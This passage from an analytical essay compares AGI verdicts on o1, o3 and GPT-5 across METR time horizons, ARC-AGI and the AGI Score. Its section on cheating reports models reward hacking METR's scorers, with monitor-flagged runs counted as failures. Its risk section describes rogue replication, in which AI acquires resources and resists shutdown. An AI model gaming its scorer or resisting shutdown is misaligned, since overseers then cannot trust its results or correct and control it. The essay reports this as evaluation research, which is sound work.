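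The penalty was partly justified. METR found that predictions for unseen tasks improved when it gave all models the same slope, and Nguyen and Fithian confirmed this. Separate slopes for each model apparently capture more noise than information.

### Cheating and broken tasks

Because a program does the scoring, an AI system can sometimes succeed by fooling the program, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, one RE-Bench task requires the solver to build a language model without certain standard functions. Kwa and colleagues noted that AI models sometimes use the forbidden functions indirectly, in a way the automatic check cannot detect.

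METR uses other language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find runs in which a model may have gamed the scorer, and several people review those runs. It counts clear cheating as failure, so o3's time horizon would be longer if the runs in which it cheated counted as successes.

METR's November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a successor to GPT-5 for programming, shows how much counting cheating as failure can lower a time horizon. A monitoring program based on GPT-5 flagged 27 of 385 runs, and reviewers confirmed real cheating in 14 of them, about 4% of all runs. Counting those 14 as failures cut the model's 50% horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes, and lowered the upper end of the interval from ten hours to six.

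The case for counting cheating as failure is strong. Someone who asks for a faster program does not want one that tricks the timer, and METR disqualified only cases it considered unambiguous. Still, this is a decision about what counts as success, and it changed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon by an hour. o3 and GPT-5 may have cheated more or less often than that model, so the effect on their time horizons may be proportionally larger or smaller.

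Broken tasks, by contrast, lower the measured horizons. METR read through failed runs and found seven tasks that were ambiguous or required something the AI system's environment did not provide. Leaving them out raised GPT-5's horizon by about 28%, from 2 hours 17 minutes to nearly three hours. METR kept the lower figure because it had looked for faults only in tasks that models failed, and checking successful runs might have revealed tasks that were too easy to pass.

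More computation would probably not have changed the results much. METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max up to 32 million tokens per attempt, the largest budget it had used, and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. METR thought the other models in the comparison were also unlikely to benefit from more tokens. But on ARC-AGI-1, extra computation had clearly helped o3-preview.

### What a two-hour horizon means

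A two-hour time horizon refers to tasks that would take a person two hours, not to how long the model works on its own. METR says AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write the code in one go and have to look up less. A task must also be a single piece of work that cannot easily be split up, so solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems counts as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

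METR's time horizons apply to the kinds of work it tests, mainly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. When METR applied the method to other fields, it found fairly similar horizons in mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for computer work that depends on seeing the screen. At that ratio, a model with a two-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of one to three minutes in visual computer use. METR also puts the horizon of Claude 4.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, at about two minutes for real-world coffee-making.

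Even within software, METR's human times come from skilled contractors who had never seen the projects before, so METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours. On issues from one of METR's own software projects, Kwa and colleagues found that the project's maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster than the contractors. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. If the same ratio held for GPT-5's 137-minute time horizon, it would correspond to between 8 and 27 minutes of a maintainer's work.

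o1 took part in this experiment. The maintainers graded its solutions as they would grade a colleague's, from 0 for a fix that needed a fundamental rewrite to 1 for one they could accept as it was. On two of the six pieces of work, o1 averaged 0.85 or better, and on the other four it scored zero every time. One of its successes was the fix that had taken the contractor 81 minutes. The results were in line with what o1's performance on the main tasks predicts if contractors' times determine the length of a task, and worse than it predicts if maintainers' times do. Six pieces of work are too few to measure the gap precisely, but they make it clear that the horizon is in a newcomer's hours.

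Kwa and colleagues also read 32 of o1's failed runs and found that it gave up too early in half of them. It got stuck repeating the same failed action in only two, whereas a 2023 version of GPT-4 did so in 12 of 31. However, o1 could do more of the tasks than GPT-4, so its failures came from harder ones.

Real jobs are also messier than METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and results a program can check. Most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. Kwa and colleagues rated tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as limited resources or a changing environment, and found that among tasks of the same length, AI models did worse on the messier ones. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a small set of real software tasks on which an AI agent's code often passed all the automatic tests but "very rarely passed manual review".

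A controlled trial also supports this. In early 2025, when the best models already had horizons of about an hour, METR found that AI tools gave experienced open-source developers little or no gain in productivity, even on short tasks. Unlike the contractors, these developers had the advantage of knowing their projects well.

A 50% chance of success is not enough to delegate a job, and METR noted that some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. No one can read the time horizon for that success rate off the current curve. METR estimated that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks at each length, almost none of them faulty.

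### METR's conclusion about risk

METR used the horizon to help judge whether models like GPT-5 could soon become dangerous without human direction. This is a narrower question than whether GPT-5 was AGI, which METR did not answer. It considered two ways this danger could arise. In AI R&D automation, AI systems speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, or otherwise set off a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities. In rogue replication, AI systems acquire the computers and money they need to run independently, and keep them when people try to shut them down.

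In August 2025, METR concluded that further incremental development of models similar to GPT-5 in thinking mode was unlikely to pose risks in either way. By "incremental" it meant an improvement no larger than the one from o3 to GPT-5, with no important change in how the models work or what they have access to. By the estimates of the time, that covered models with a time horizon of up to about three hours and twenty minutes. METR later decided that such limits would be better defined by time or computing power, because a limit defined by capability is partly circular.

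METR argued in its November report that a tenfold speed-up in AI research would require AI to do nearly all the engineering with very little supervision. If checking and correcting a piece of AI-written code takes more than a tenth of the time needed to write it by hand, people cannot work ten times faster, however quickly the AI writes. Models that fail half of their two-hour tasks need a lot of checking. Rogue replication would require reliable work in the real world against people trying to stop it, and METR thought that agents did worse in messy real settings than in its tests. METR also gave the models two tasks that it estimated would take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours, which were to write a program for planning stargazing trips and a text adventure game. GPT-5 failed all its attempts at both.

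Besides the time horizon, METR analysed the models' written reasoning and relied on statements from OpenAI, for example that the company had no evidence contradicting METR's main results and had not artificially suppressed the models' relevant capabilities. METR did not verify these statements independently. For the November report, OpenAI had the right to review the text before publication. METR said it had changed none of its conclusions as a result, but that readers should not treat the arrangement as formal oversight. METR's conclusion is therefore less independent than ARC Prize's rejection of o3 as AGI, which anyone can compare with the public puzzles, but it is well argued and addresses a question that puzzle scores could not settle.

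METR had to choose a cut-off to get from a number of hours to "low risk". In November 2025 it extrapolated the trend for OpenAI's models under pessimistic assumptions and got a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. It raised this to an upper bound of 20 hours to allow for other ways of doing the calculation, and judged that 20 hours was still too low for catastrophe by either route. METR based that judgement on its experience of how AI systems behave outside tests, not on a measurement, and another organisation could reasonably choose a cut-off of five hours or fifty.

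The 20-hour cut-off has since become hard to apply, as METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the enlarged task set as nearly saturated, meaning the best models already solve most of it.

The same model can be rated differently depending on the cut-off. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to their own contractors and got a human horizon of about an hour and a half. By that standard, o3 roughly matched skilled professionals and GPT-5 was ahead of them. They considered the figure artificially low because the pay scheme encouraged contractors to guess or give up early and move on to another task. Since the contractors could spend up to eight hours on each task, a fair human horizon would be closer to eight hours, and GPT-5 falls well short of that on either estimate.

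For AGI, Kwa and colleagues discussed a much higher cut-off of one month, or about 167 working hours. They took it from Richard Ngo, who defined a one-month AGI as an AI that outperforms most knowledgeable people who have a month to work on a task. He argued that such a system would have to be better than people at writing large programs, founding companies and making scientific discoveries. New employees also start to be useful after about a month, so an AI with that horizon might be able to learn a job as they do. GPT-5's first published horizon is about six doublings short of one month. Kwa and colleagues acknowledged that a model with a one-month horizon on METR's tasks would have met the standard only for software and research work, whereas Ngo's definition covers tasks in general.

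Nobody has fixed a number of hours for OpenAI's "Agents" level, so a horizon cannot place a model there either.

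## GPT-5's score of 57% on ten cognitive abilities

METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon but did not judge whether it was AGI. Two months later, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song et al., 2025) scored it on a scale from 0% to 100%, where 100% means AGI. GPT-5 got 57%, and GPT-4, the 2023 model included for comparison, got 27%.

Dan Hendrycks works at the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in the United States. His 32 co-authors include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Gary Marcus, who had rejected Cowen's claim about o3 six months earlier. Kevin McGrew, another co-author, is a psychologist who helped develop the theory of human abilities on which the score is based.

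"A Definition of AGI" counts an AI system as AGI if its "cognitive versatility and proficiency", or breadth and depth, are at least those of a well-educated adult. The comparison is with one adult, so a model doesn't need the combined knowledge of doctors, lawyers and engineers. Physical skill doesn't count, and neither does economic value, because the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent.

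### The theory behind the ten abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues used the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory to list what a well-educated adult can do. The theory comes from more than a century of factor analysis, a statistical method for finding out which test scores go together. For example, if people who remember long strings of digits are usually also good at rearranging them in their heads, but only slightly better than others at telling musical notes apart, the two digit skills probably draw on one ability and the musical skill on another.

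The theory has three levels. The lowest consists of narrow skills, such as judging a rhythm or repeating a short sequence, which group into broad abilities, such as hearing or working memory. The highest is general intelligence, or *g*, which the theory includes because people who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in the others. Since about 2000, almost all the major intelligence tests that psychologists give to individuals have followed this scheme.

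*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) says that AI researchers have argued about general intelligence "largely without reference" to the research on human tests, although that research defines the term. Hendrycks's group is an exception. The list of abilities it used existed long before GPT-5, whereas OpenAI's executives made up their own five levels.

*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes McGrew's list as having 16 broad abilities and more than 80 narrow ones. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted it into ten abilities, each worth 10% of the AGI Score. They dropped smell, touch and bodily movement. They merged general with specialist knowledge, and the speed of simple mental work with reaction time. They also split long-term memory into storing new memories and retrieving old ones.

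### How a grader awards the points

Each ability breaks down into smaller tasks worth between one and six points out of the total of 100. There is no fixed set of questions. Instead, the paper describes each task, gives examples and often names an existing benchmark with a pass mark. A person then decides whether the AI system can do the task. These are some of the rules:

- *Science.* A model gets both points if it earns the top mark on the Advanced Placement exams, which American high-school students take, in two subjects out of physics, chemistry and biology.
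- *Writing.* A score of 4 out of 6 on essay questions from the GRE, an exam for applicants to graduate school, is enough for all three points.
- *Hallucination.* To get the four points, a model must hallucinate on fewer than 5% of the SimpleQA questions without searching the web.
- *Visual reasoning.* Both points require more than 80% on each of five benchmarks, one of which is about reading clocks.
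- *Speed.* There is one point for each of ten simple tasks that the model does at least as fast as the average well-educated adult.

Hendrycks and colleagues prefer task descriptions because contamination can spoil a well-known test, and because a dataset rarely covers everything a task involves. They advise graders to reword questions and try similar ones. They accept that two graders may disagree, and expect different people to publish their own estimates and readers to judge whether the grading was reasonable.

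The human reference also varies from task to task. For speed it is the average well-educated adult. The top Advanced Placement mark often corresponds to about the best fifth of the people who take the exam, full marks in algebra require competition problems, and full marks in induction require a place in the top tenth. One of the points for vision goes to systems that can generate short videos, such as a clip of a grizzly bear catching a fish, which no adult can do unaided. (The paper concedes that people often need tools to express a complicated mental image, and keeps image and video generation as a stand-in for imagination.)

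An ordinary graduate would therefore score less than 100%. Someone who has forgotten calculus would lose two points for that alone. The paper says that 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered every tested area, not just anyone with a degree, but it reports no score for any actual person. Nobody knows how GPT-5's 57% of the available points compares with what a typical well-educated adult would get.

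### GPT-5's ten scores

The last column of the table comes from the sub-scores in the paper.

| Ability | GPT-5's points out of 10 | Where it lost points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 9 | Culture, 1 of 2 |
| Reading and writing | 10 | None |
| Mathematics | 10 | None |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 7 | Induction, 2 of 4; adapting to changed rules, 0 of 1 |
| Working memory | 4 | Sound, 0 of 2; images and video, 1 of 4; combinations of these with text, 1 of 2 |
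| Long-term memory storage | 0 | Everything |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | Avoiding hallucinations, 0 of 4; fluency, 4 of 6 |
| Visual processing | 4 | Perception, 2 of 4; generation, 2 of 3; reasoning, 0 of 2; scanning, 0 of 1 |
| Auditory processing | 6 | Voice, 2 of 3; sounds within words, rhythm and music, 0 of 3 |
| Speed | 3 | Everything except reading, writing and arithmetic |

GPT-5 did worst on long-term memory storage, where both it and GPT-4 scored zero. The tests check whether a system remembers something it learned earlier. For example, a grader teaches the model a named cipher, shows it a 3,000-word story or gives it a phone number, then asks about it after 48 hours' worth of other experiences. The questions must come in a new session so that the model cannot reread the conversation. Hendrycks and colleagues call this lack of long-term memory a form of amnesia, because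 the user has to explain the context again every time.

GPT-5 scored only 3 out of 10 for speed, although it writes far faster than a person. The seven tasks on which it earned no points include finding an object in a picture, reacting to a flash in a video, picking out the angriest of several voices and drawing circles with a mouse. Most of these involve images or sound, which GPT-5 processed slowly. Unnecessary thinking also counts toward the time limit.

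The hallucination rule explains most of the low score for retrieval. Four points require a hallucination rate below 5%, and OpenAI's own tests had found rates of 44% for o1 and 51% for o3 on the same questions. A model that cut its rate from 50% to 10% would gain no points. GPT-5 also missed two of the six points for fluency, which means producing many ideas, words or drawings within a minute. The published table doesn't show which two, but sketching shapes and naming objects in a slideshow are the most likely, since the other four tasks need only text.

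Similar thresholds lower the vision score. A system gets two points if it is good at one of five perception tasks, and two more only if it is good at all five. GPT-5 got two points, so it may be good at only one of the tasks or as many as four. Visual reasoning and scanning each earn either full points or none.

GPT-5 lost 43 points, including ten for memory storage, seven for speed and four for hallucinations. Another sixteen were for vision, hearing and the parts of working memory that involve images or sound. So a large part of the gap between GPT-5 and AGI on this measure comes from abilities a text-based assistant seldom needs. The rest of the gap is harder to excuse, because forgetting and making things up make an assistant worse.

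GPT-5 answered in "Auto" mode, in which a router chooses the model, whereas OpenAI's benchmarks and METR's time horizon are for the reasoning model. Running everything in thinking mode might have raised the reasoning score, but it could also have lowered GPT-5's three-point score for speed. The 57% is a score for the product as most customers used it, which isn't necessarily the version that would score highest.

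An early version of the paper gave GPT-5 58%, and some later work, such as Fourati's *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), still uses that figure. The sub-scores in Fourati's appendix, which come from Hendrycks's group, add up to 57, so the first total may have been a mistake.

Neither o1 nor o3 has such a score. The August 2026 copy of the project's website, where Hendrycks and colleagues present the framework, lists only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so newer models have no official score either. Anyone can grade a model using the published descriptions, except on the induction puzzles, which remain private.

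### How much induction puzzles count

Induction, or working out a rule from examples as in ARC-AGI, is worth four points out of 100. The test is Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which the solver has to identify the missing figure in an abstract pattern.

Hendrycks's group has two private sets of these puzzles, each with a version in pictures and a version in words. For each version, the grader finds the model's percentile against a human population on both sets and averages the two. An average below the 50th percentile earns no points, one from the 50th up to the 90th earns one, and one at the 90th or above earns two. GPT-5 got two of the four possible points, which could mean one for each version, or two for one and none for the other.

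ARC-AGI appears in this appendix only as a related test, without a pass mark, so GPT-5's 9.9% on ARC-AGI-2 did not directly affect its score. GPT-5 would have scored 55% if it had failed every induction puzzle and 59% if it had solved them all. A model that did everything else perfectly but solved no induction puzzles would score 96%. The appendix also links ARC Prize's third test to another one-point task, which requires guessing a sorting rule from feedback and noticing when the rule changes without warning. A model that failed this task too would score 95%.

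Chollet would say that a model that scored 95% but still failed puzzles people find easy was plainly not AGI. It would also fall short of the Hendrycks definition, which requires 100%, but a reader who saw the score would think that AGI had almost arrived.

In people, on-the-spot reasoning strongly predicts performance on other mental tests, which would justify giving it a high weight in the total score. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this relationship need not hold for AI systems, so they gave every broad ability the same 10% weight "to reflect agnosticism" about which ones matter most. GPT-5's scores of 7 for reasoning and 0 for memory storage support their caution.

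### The same ten scores, added up differently

The paper acknowledges that its equal weights are one choice among many and that others could be reasonable. On the first four abilities in the table alone (knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, and on-the-spot reasoning), GPT-5 gets 36 of 40 points, or 90%. Leaving out vision, hearing and speed, on the grounds that a blind or deaf person, or a slow thinker, can still be intelligent, gives 44 of 70, or 63%. Replacing the two long-term memory abilities with McGrew's single one, scored at the average of GPT-5's 0 and 4, gives 55 of 90, or 61%.

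Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. A system that scores 90% on speed and nothing on storage gets nine points, exactly as many as one that scores 90% on storage and nothing on speed. But a slow system can still learn, while a system that cannot store anything cannot build on experience. Reynolds proposes to set each weight *w* by the formula

w = λg + (1 − λ)s

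Here *g* measures how closely an ability is tied to general intelligence in people, *s* measures how much other abilities depend on it, and λ is between 0.6 and 0.9, so the human data count for more. The example weights are 14% for reasoning, 13% each for knowledge and mathematics, 12% each for working memory and for reading and writing, 8% each for vision and hearing, 7% each for storage and retrieval, and 6% for speed.

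With these weights GPT-5 scores 64%, seven points more than with equal weights. The proposal was meant to keep a system without memory from looking too good, but it does the opposite because it cuts the weight of memory storage from 10% to 7%. Abilities more closely tied to general intelligence in people get more weight, and language models are strongest in several of them. Relying more on human data therefore did not make the test stricter, though Reynolds calls the numbers illustrative and sensibly recommends reporting them next to the equal-weight score.

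Low scores reduce a geometric mean much more than they reduce an ordinary average. The geometric mean is the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, so a single zero makes the result zero.

| Way of combining GPT-5's ten scores | Result |
| --- | --- |
| First four abilities only | 90% |
| Weights proposed by Reynolds | 64% |
| Without vision, hearing and speed | 63% |
| Storage and retrieval as one ability | 61% |
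| Average of all ten | 57% |
| Geometric mean | 0% |

Memory storage accounts for almost all of the penalty in the last row. The other nine scores have a geometric mean of 58% and an ordinary average of 63%, so the unevenness among them lowers GPT-5's result by only about five points.

Hendrycks and colleagues know that an average can hide a severe weakness. They compare a mind to an engine whose weakest part limits its power, and they warn that a system with an AGI Score of 90% but a zero for memory storage would be severely limited. They recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total. Oddly, they still calculate that total as a sum, the one common method that ignores the limit set by the weakest part. They kept the total for convenience, and it is the figure people quote.

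### Fourati's stricter measure

Fourati proposes a formula that penalises weak spots without dropping straight to zero. The starting point is a family of averages with an adjustable exponent *p*, where *s*₁ to *s*₁₀ are the ten scores:

AGI_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average, and a strong ability can fully make up for a weak one. As *p* falls, weak scores pull the result down more. At 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, and at −1 the stricter harmonic mean. If *p* falls without limit, only the lowest score matters.

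Instead of choosing one value, the measure averages the results over all values of *p* from −1 to 1:

AGI_AUC = ½ ∫ AGI_p dp, from p = −1 to p = 1

AUC stands for "area under the curve". For GPT-5, the curve starts at 58% when *p* is 1 and falls to 50% at 0.5, 16% at 0 and almost zero at −0.5. The average over the whole range is 24%, compared with 7% for GPT-4.

The argument for the measure is that mental abilities depend on each other. For example, reasoning needs working memory and learning needs long-term storage, so excellent mathematics cannot make up for an inability to remember. Fourati considered using the lowest score, but it would change only when the weakest ability improved, so it would miss most progress.

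The idea is reasonable, but the figure of 24% depends heavily on two choices. To avoid multiplying by zero, the calculation replaces a zero with a millionth of full marks, so the geometric mean is 16% instead of zero. If GPT-5 had earned 1% on memory storage, its ordinary total would have risen by only a tenth of a point, but Fourati's measure would have risen to about 36%. The range of *p* matters as much. Averaging from 0 to 1, which still penalizes uneven scores, gives about 45%.

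Fourati cites results from other tests as evidence. GPT-5 scored about 10% on ARC-AGI-2, and GPT-5 Pro, a more expensive version, scored about 18%, which is closer to 24% than to 58%. GPT-4 scored about 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems, which is close to GPT-4's 7%. This support is weak because the percentage of puzzles a model solves doesn't measure its ability as a percentage of human ability, and it depends on how hard the designers made the puzzles. By late 2026 the best models solved more than 90% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, but it would be rash to infer that their abilities had become balanced.

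A harsh penalty for zeros also gives absurd results for some people. A deaf adult would get little or nothing for hearing, and a geometric mean would then put her general intelligence near zero. An ordinary average would lower her score by somewhat more than ten points, which is also wrong but less so. Penalising a zero makes sense only for abilities that general intelligence requires. Memory storage is more plausibly one of these than hearing is, but neither formula identifies which abilities those are.

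### Whether a theory of human abilities fits AI

The theory's independence from the AI industry is a strength, since psychologists developed it without any thought of rating GPT-5. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) separates the theory from the later decisions about how to adapt the tests, how to weight them and when to certify a system as AGI. Those decisions were discretionary, and the people who make them should disclose them. Hendrycks's group disclosed a great deal, including every weight and many pass marks. For GPT-5, though, its paper gives the sub-scores but not the answers behind them, so an outsider cannot check a particular judgement without repeating the test.

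*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* also points out that the definition does not state whether it is enough for a system to do tasks when asked. Most of the ten abilities involve answering questions or following instructions, so a system could score very well without ever starting anything on its own. Such a system would not count as AGI under OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems".

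A more basic objection is that factor analysis describes how people differ from one another. The broad abilities are real groupings in people because the skills within each tend to rise and fall together, but they may not do so in a language model. In hearing, for example, GPT-5 got all four points for transcribing speech, including noisy speech, and none for telling whether two nonsense words rhyme, keeping a beat or judging which of two notes is higher. A person who can follow a conversation in a noisy pub can usually tell whether "tref" rhymes with "gref". GPT-5's six points for hearing therefore combine very good and very bad results, whereas in a person they might reflect a moderate level of one ability.

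The best reply is that the definition uses people only as the target. If AGI means matching a well-educated adult, the list has to cover what such an adult can do, however the AI system does it and whether or not GPT-5's skills fall into the same groups as ours. This is a convincing defence of the list, and it fits with the definition not assuming that human correlations carry over to AI. It is less convincing for the total score, because the groups decide the weights. For example, transcribing speech is worth four points and all of deduction is worth two, and nothing in the human data requires this.

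Another dispute is about workarounds, which Hendrycks and colleagues call "capability contortions". A model without long-term storage can reread a very long conversation, and a model that misremembers facts can look them up. Hendrycks and colleagues think these workarounds hide weaknesses. Rereading takes a lot of computation, and they doubt it will work for tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. Most of the memory tests therefore ban such help. But people also rely on notes and libraries, and an employer who wants a job done may not care whether a fact came from memory. Reynolds takes a middle view, distinguishing aids that extend what a system can do from aids that replace something it lacks.

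Reynolds also criticises one-off testing. If a model scores 70% on reasoning today and 30% on similar problems tomorrow, the first score is weak evidence of its lasting ability. Reynolds suggests repeating the whole set of tests under changed conditions to check that the strengths and weaknesses keep the same pattern, that the system retains what it has learned across sessions, and that it makes fewer mistakes when it can try again. The AGI Score partly meets this demand because its storage tests already require a new session and a delay, but the other nine abilities have no such check.

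### Altman's verdict on GPT-5

Altman had already called GPT-5 "clearly a model that is generally intelligent" at a press briefing before its release on 7 August 2025, as IEEE Spectrum and ScienceAlert reported. According to Windows Central, which took the remarks from Business Insider, he added in the same sentence that by most people's definition of AGI "we're still missing something quite important, or many things quite important".

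The one he named was that GPT-5 does not keep learning from new things it finds after its release. He said that kind of learning "feels like AGI" to him. He also thought GPT-5 was "a significant fraction of the way to something very AGI-like" compared with GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020.

This is more modest than Altman's claim that o1 had "clearly" reached level 2, and it fits the AGI Score well. Two months later Hendrycks's group gave GPT-5 a zero for the ability he had singled out, and called memory storage perhaps the most significant bottleneck. The agreement carries some weight because Altman had a commercial reason to understate the gap. However, his remark contains no measurement, and "a significant fraction" could mean 30% as easily as 57%.

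For Altman, a model can be generally intelligent and still not be AGI. The Hendrycks definition doesn't allow this, because it equates general intelligence with the full breadth of a well-educated adult's abilities, and GPT-5 had a little over half of that. Altman's full sentence is consistent with the 57% score, but a headline quoting only the first half would contradict it.

They also differ on how much learning matters. Full marks for storage, with nothing else changed, would have raised GPT-5's score to 67%. Altman didn't say how much closer to AGI continual learning would bring a model, but he chose it as his example. He may also have meant something more demanding than the storage tests, some of which only require a model to remember a phone number, a grocery list or how a user prefers to sign emails. A system could pass those tests by saving the information in a file, without learning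 anything in his sense, if the grader didn't count the file as an outside tool.

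## Which criteria produce which verdict

Altman's remark about GPT-5 and the 57% score from Hendrycks and colleagues are consistent, although the remark was an impression and the score came from a checklist. Most of the other verdicts are harder to reconcile because the judges chose different tasks, compared the models with different people, allowed different amounts of help and used different rules to turn the results into a verdict.

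| Verdict | Tasks sampled | Human reference | Combining rule | Pass mark | Resources allowed | Model version | Judge's interest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Altman: o1 is at level 2 | Not stated, apart from some Python tasks | Person with a doctorate and no tools | None stated | None published | No limit stated | o1-preview on sale, o1 unreleased | Sells the model |
| ARC Prize: o3-preview is not AGI | Coloured-grid puzzles | Ordinary people | Worst gap anyone can find | No easy task left that AI fails | 6 or 1,024 samples per task; training on 75% of the public training tasks | o3-preview | Writes the puzzles; planned joint work with OpenAI |
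| Cowen: o3 is AGI | Questions he thought of | His own expectations, then human experts | Overall impression | "I know it when I see it" | Whatever OpenAI's product offered | Released o3 | Commentator; an enthusiast, by Marcus's account |
| Mollick: o3 is a "Jagged AGI" | A business plan, a riddle and everyday use | Left open | Strong areas against weak ones | "Enough areas" | Web search and code | Released o3 | Academic who writes about using AI |
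| ARC Prize: o3 scores about 3% on ARC-AGI-2 | 120 harder puzzles | Volunteers in San Diego | Share of puzzles solved | None for AGI | Medium effort; no direct ARC training, according to OpenAI | Released o3 | Writes the puzzles |
| METR: horizons of 40, 94 and 137 minutes | Software, machine learning and cybersecurity | Skilled contractors new to the project | Fitted curve, read at 50% | None | Command line and a large token budget; cheating counts as failure | o1, o3, GPT-5 in thinking mode | Relies on OpenAI for early access |
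| Hendrycks and colleagues: GPT-5 is at 57% | Ten cognitive abilities | Well-educated adult | Sum with equal weights | 100% | No web search for facts; few memory aids | GPT-5 in "Auto" mode | Designed the scale; Marcus is a co-author |

Only METR and ARC Prize had people do the same tasks as the models under similar conditions. METR generally gave its contractors the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and ARC Prize gave its volunteers the same two attempts per puzzle. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind framework, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier attempts to measure progress, including Chollet's and the AGI Score, lack robust comparisons with people. That criticism is fair for the AGI Score and ARC-AGI-1, but ARC-AGI-2 had 407 human testers.

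ARC Prize had conflicting interests when it judged o3-preview. It needs unsolved puzzles to stay relevant, which gives it a reason to say that AGI has not arrived. But it also presented the model's results alongside Altman at an OpenAI event and wrote that it was excited to work with the company on future benchmarks. Its verdict that the model was a breakthrough but not AGI could have served both interests. Readers can still check the scores against the published rules, which they can't do with Altman's and Cowen's verdicts.

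### Averages, worst cases and thresholds

The widest disagreements come from the rule for combining results across kinds of task. Suppose a model succeeds at 95% of the tasks of nine kinds and fails every task of a tenth kind, which makes up only 2% of what users ask.

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average over what users ask | 0.98 × 95% | 93% |
| Average with equal weights | 0.9 × 95% | 85.5% |
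| Worst case | Lowest of the ten success rates | 0% |
| Threshold of 50% on most kinds | Nine of ten kinds pass | Pass |
| Threshold of 50% on every kind | The tenth kind fails | Fail |

The model is the same in every row. Cowen's judgement by use resembles the 93% because his questions came from his own interests. Chollet's test gives the zero. The AGI Score is an equal-weight average, so GPT-5's complete lack of long-term storage lowered its score by only ten points.

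Which improvements matter most also depends on the rule. If the model learned to do half the tasks of the tenth kind, its users' average would rise by one point and the equal-weight average by five. Its worst case would rise from 0% to 50%, and it would pass the threshold on every kind. A company trying to pass Chollet's test should therefore work only on the tenth kind, even though this would do little to satisfy its customers.

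Adding an eleventh kind of task can raise or lower an equal-weight average, but it can never raise the minimum, so a worst-case verdict can only get stricter or stay the same as tests are added. Chollet's test is a worst-case rule, which is why ARC-AGI-2 could wipe out o3's apparent progress on ARC-AGI-1. ARC-AGI-2 would have had far less effect on an average over a hundred benchmarks.

If systems are rated by their worst task, the rule must limit which tasks count. Otherwise people would fail too, because everyone does very badly at something. Chollet's limit, which counts only tasks that regular humans find easy, is not enough by itself, because the average volunteer would still fail a rule that required one person to solve every ARC-AGI-2 puzzle.

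The AGI Score averages items, many of which are thresholds, but its definition of AGI is close to a worst-case rule. Since 100% means AGI, a system qualifies only if it earns every available point, and no strength in mathematics makes up for one missing point of musical judgement. In a partial score such as 57%, strengths can offset weaknesses, so reading it as "57% of an AGI" mixes up the two rules.

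*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) formalizes the strict approach. It groups tests into families such as reasoning, memory and tool use, and scores an agent in each family by its worst result on any set of tests in that family. To reach a level, the agent must clear a threshold in every family. GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, so it would miss any memory threshold above zero, whatever its other scores.

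A small change in a threshold can also change the verdict. If the pass mark for each of the ten abilities in the AGI Score were 5 points out of 10, GPT-5 would pass five. If it were 4 points, GPT-5 would pass eight, and so would meet the standard for most abilities. There is no psychological reason to prefer either mark.

METR's time horizon is one point on a curve and has no pass mark. Anyone who wants a verdict has to choose a pass mark, such as the hour and a half that METR's own contractors achieved or the 167 hours of Ngo's one-month AGI.

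### The same o3 under each criterion

Released o3 is the best model for comparing criteria, since it attracted the most verdicts.

o3 is AGI by Cowen's criterion. It is not AGI by Chollet's criterion or by the classic definition that Marcus cites, because it fails puzzles that ordinary people can do. METR puts its time horizon at 94 minutes on the original tasks. That roughly matches METR's contractors but falls far short of one month, so the verdict depends on the cut-off. o3 has no published level on OpenAI's scale. If o1 deserved level 2, then o3 surely did, but level 3 requires several days of independent action, and there is no good evidence that o3 can do that.

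Nobody has published an AGI Score for o3, but OpenAI's own tests show that it could not exceed 96%. A model loses four points if it hallucinates on 5% or more of the SimpleQA questions, and o3 did so on 51%. It would probably also score zero for memory storage, as GPT-4 did before it and GPT-5 after it, which would lower the maximum to 86%. The real score would be lower still, because these maximums assume full marks for everything else, including vision and speed.

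All of these results can be true of the same version of o3 without any judge being wrong about what it can do.

### The same criterion with another version

For the opposite comparison, the ARC-AGI-1 semi-private set keeps the tasks fixed. o3-preview scored 87.5% with 1,024 samples and 75.7% with 6, while released o3 scored 53% at medium effort and 41% at low effort. Whether these differences change the verdict depends on where the pass mark lies:

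- At 95%, roughly what Chollet expects of a smart person, all four runs fail.
- At 85%, the mark for the Grand Prize, only the most expensive run passes.
- At 64%, the average of the crowd-workers on the public evaluation tasks, both o3-preview runs pass and both released o3 runs fail. (The comparison is loose, because the crowd-workers solved different puzzles.)
- At 50%, everything passes except released o3 at low effort.

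The claim that o3 beat the average person at abstract puzzles may be true of the December model and false of the version released to the public. Chollet's "not AGI" verdict applies to both versions because none of the four scores meets his standard.

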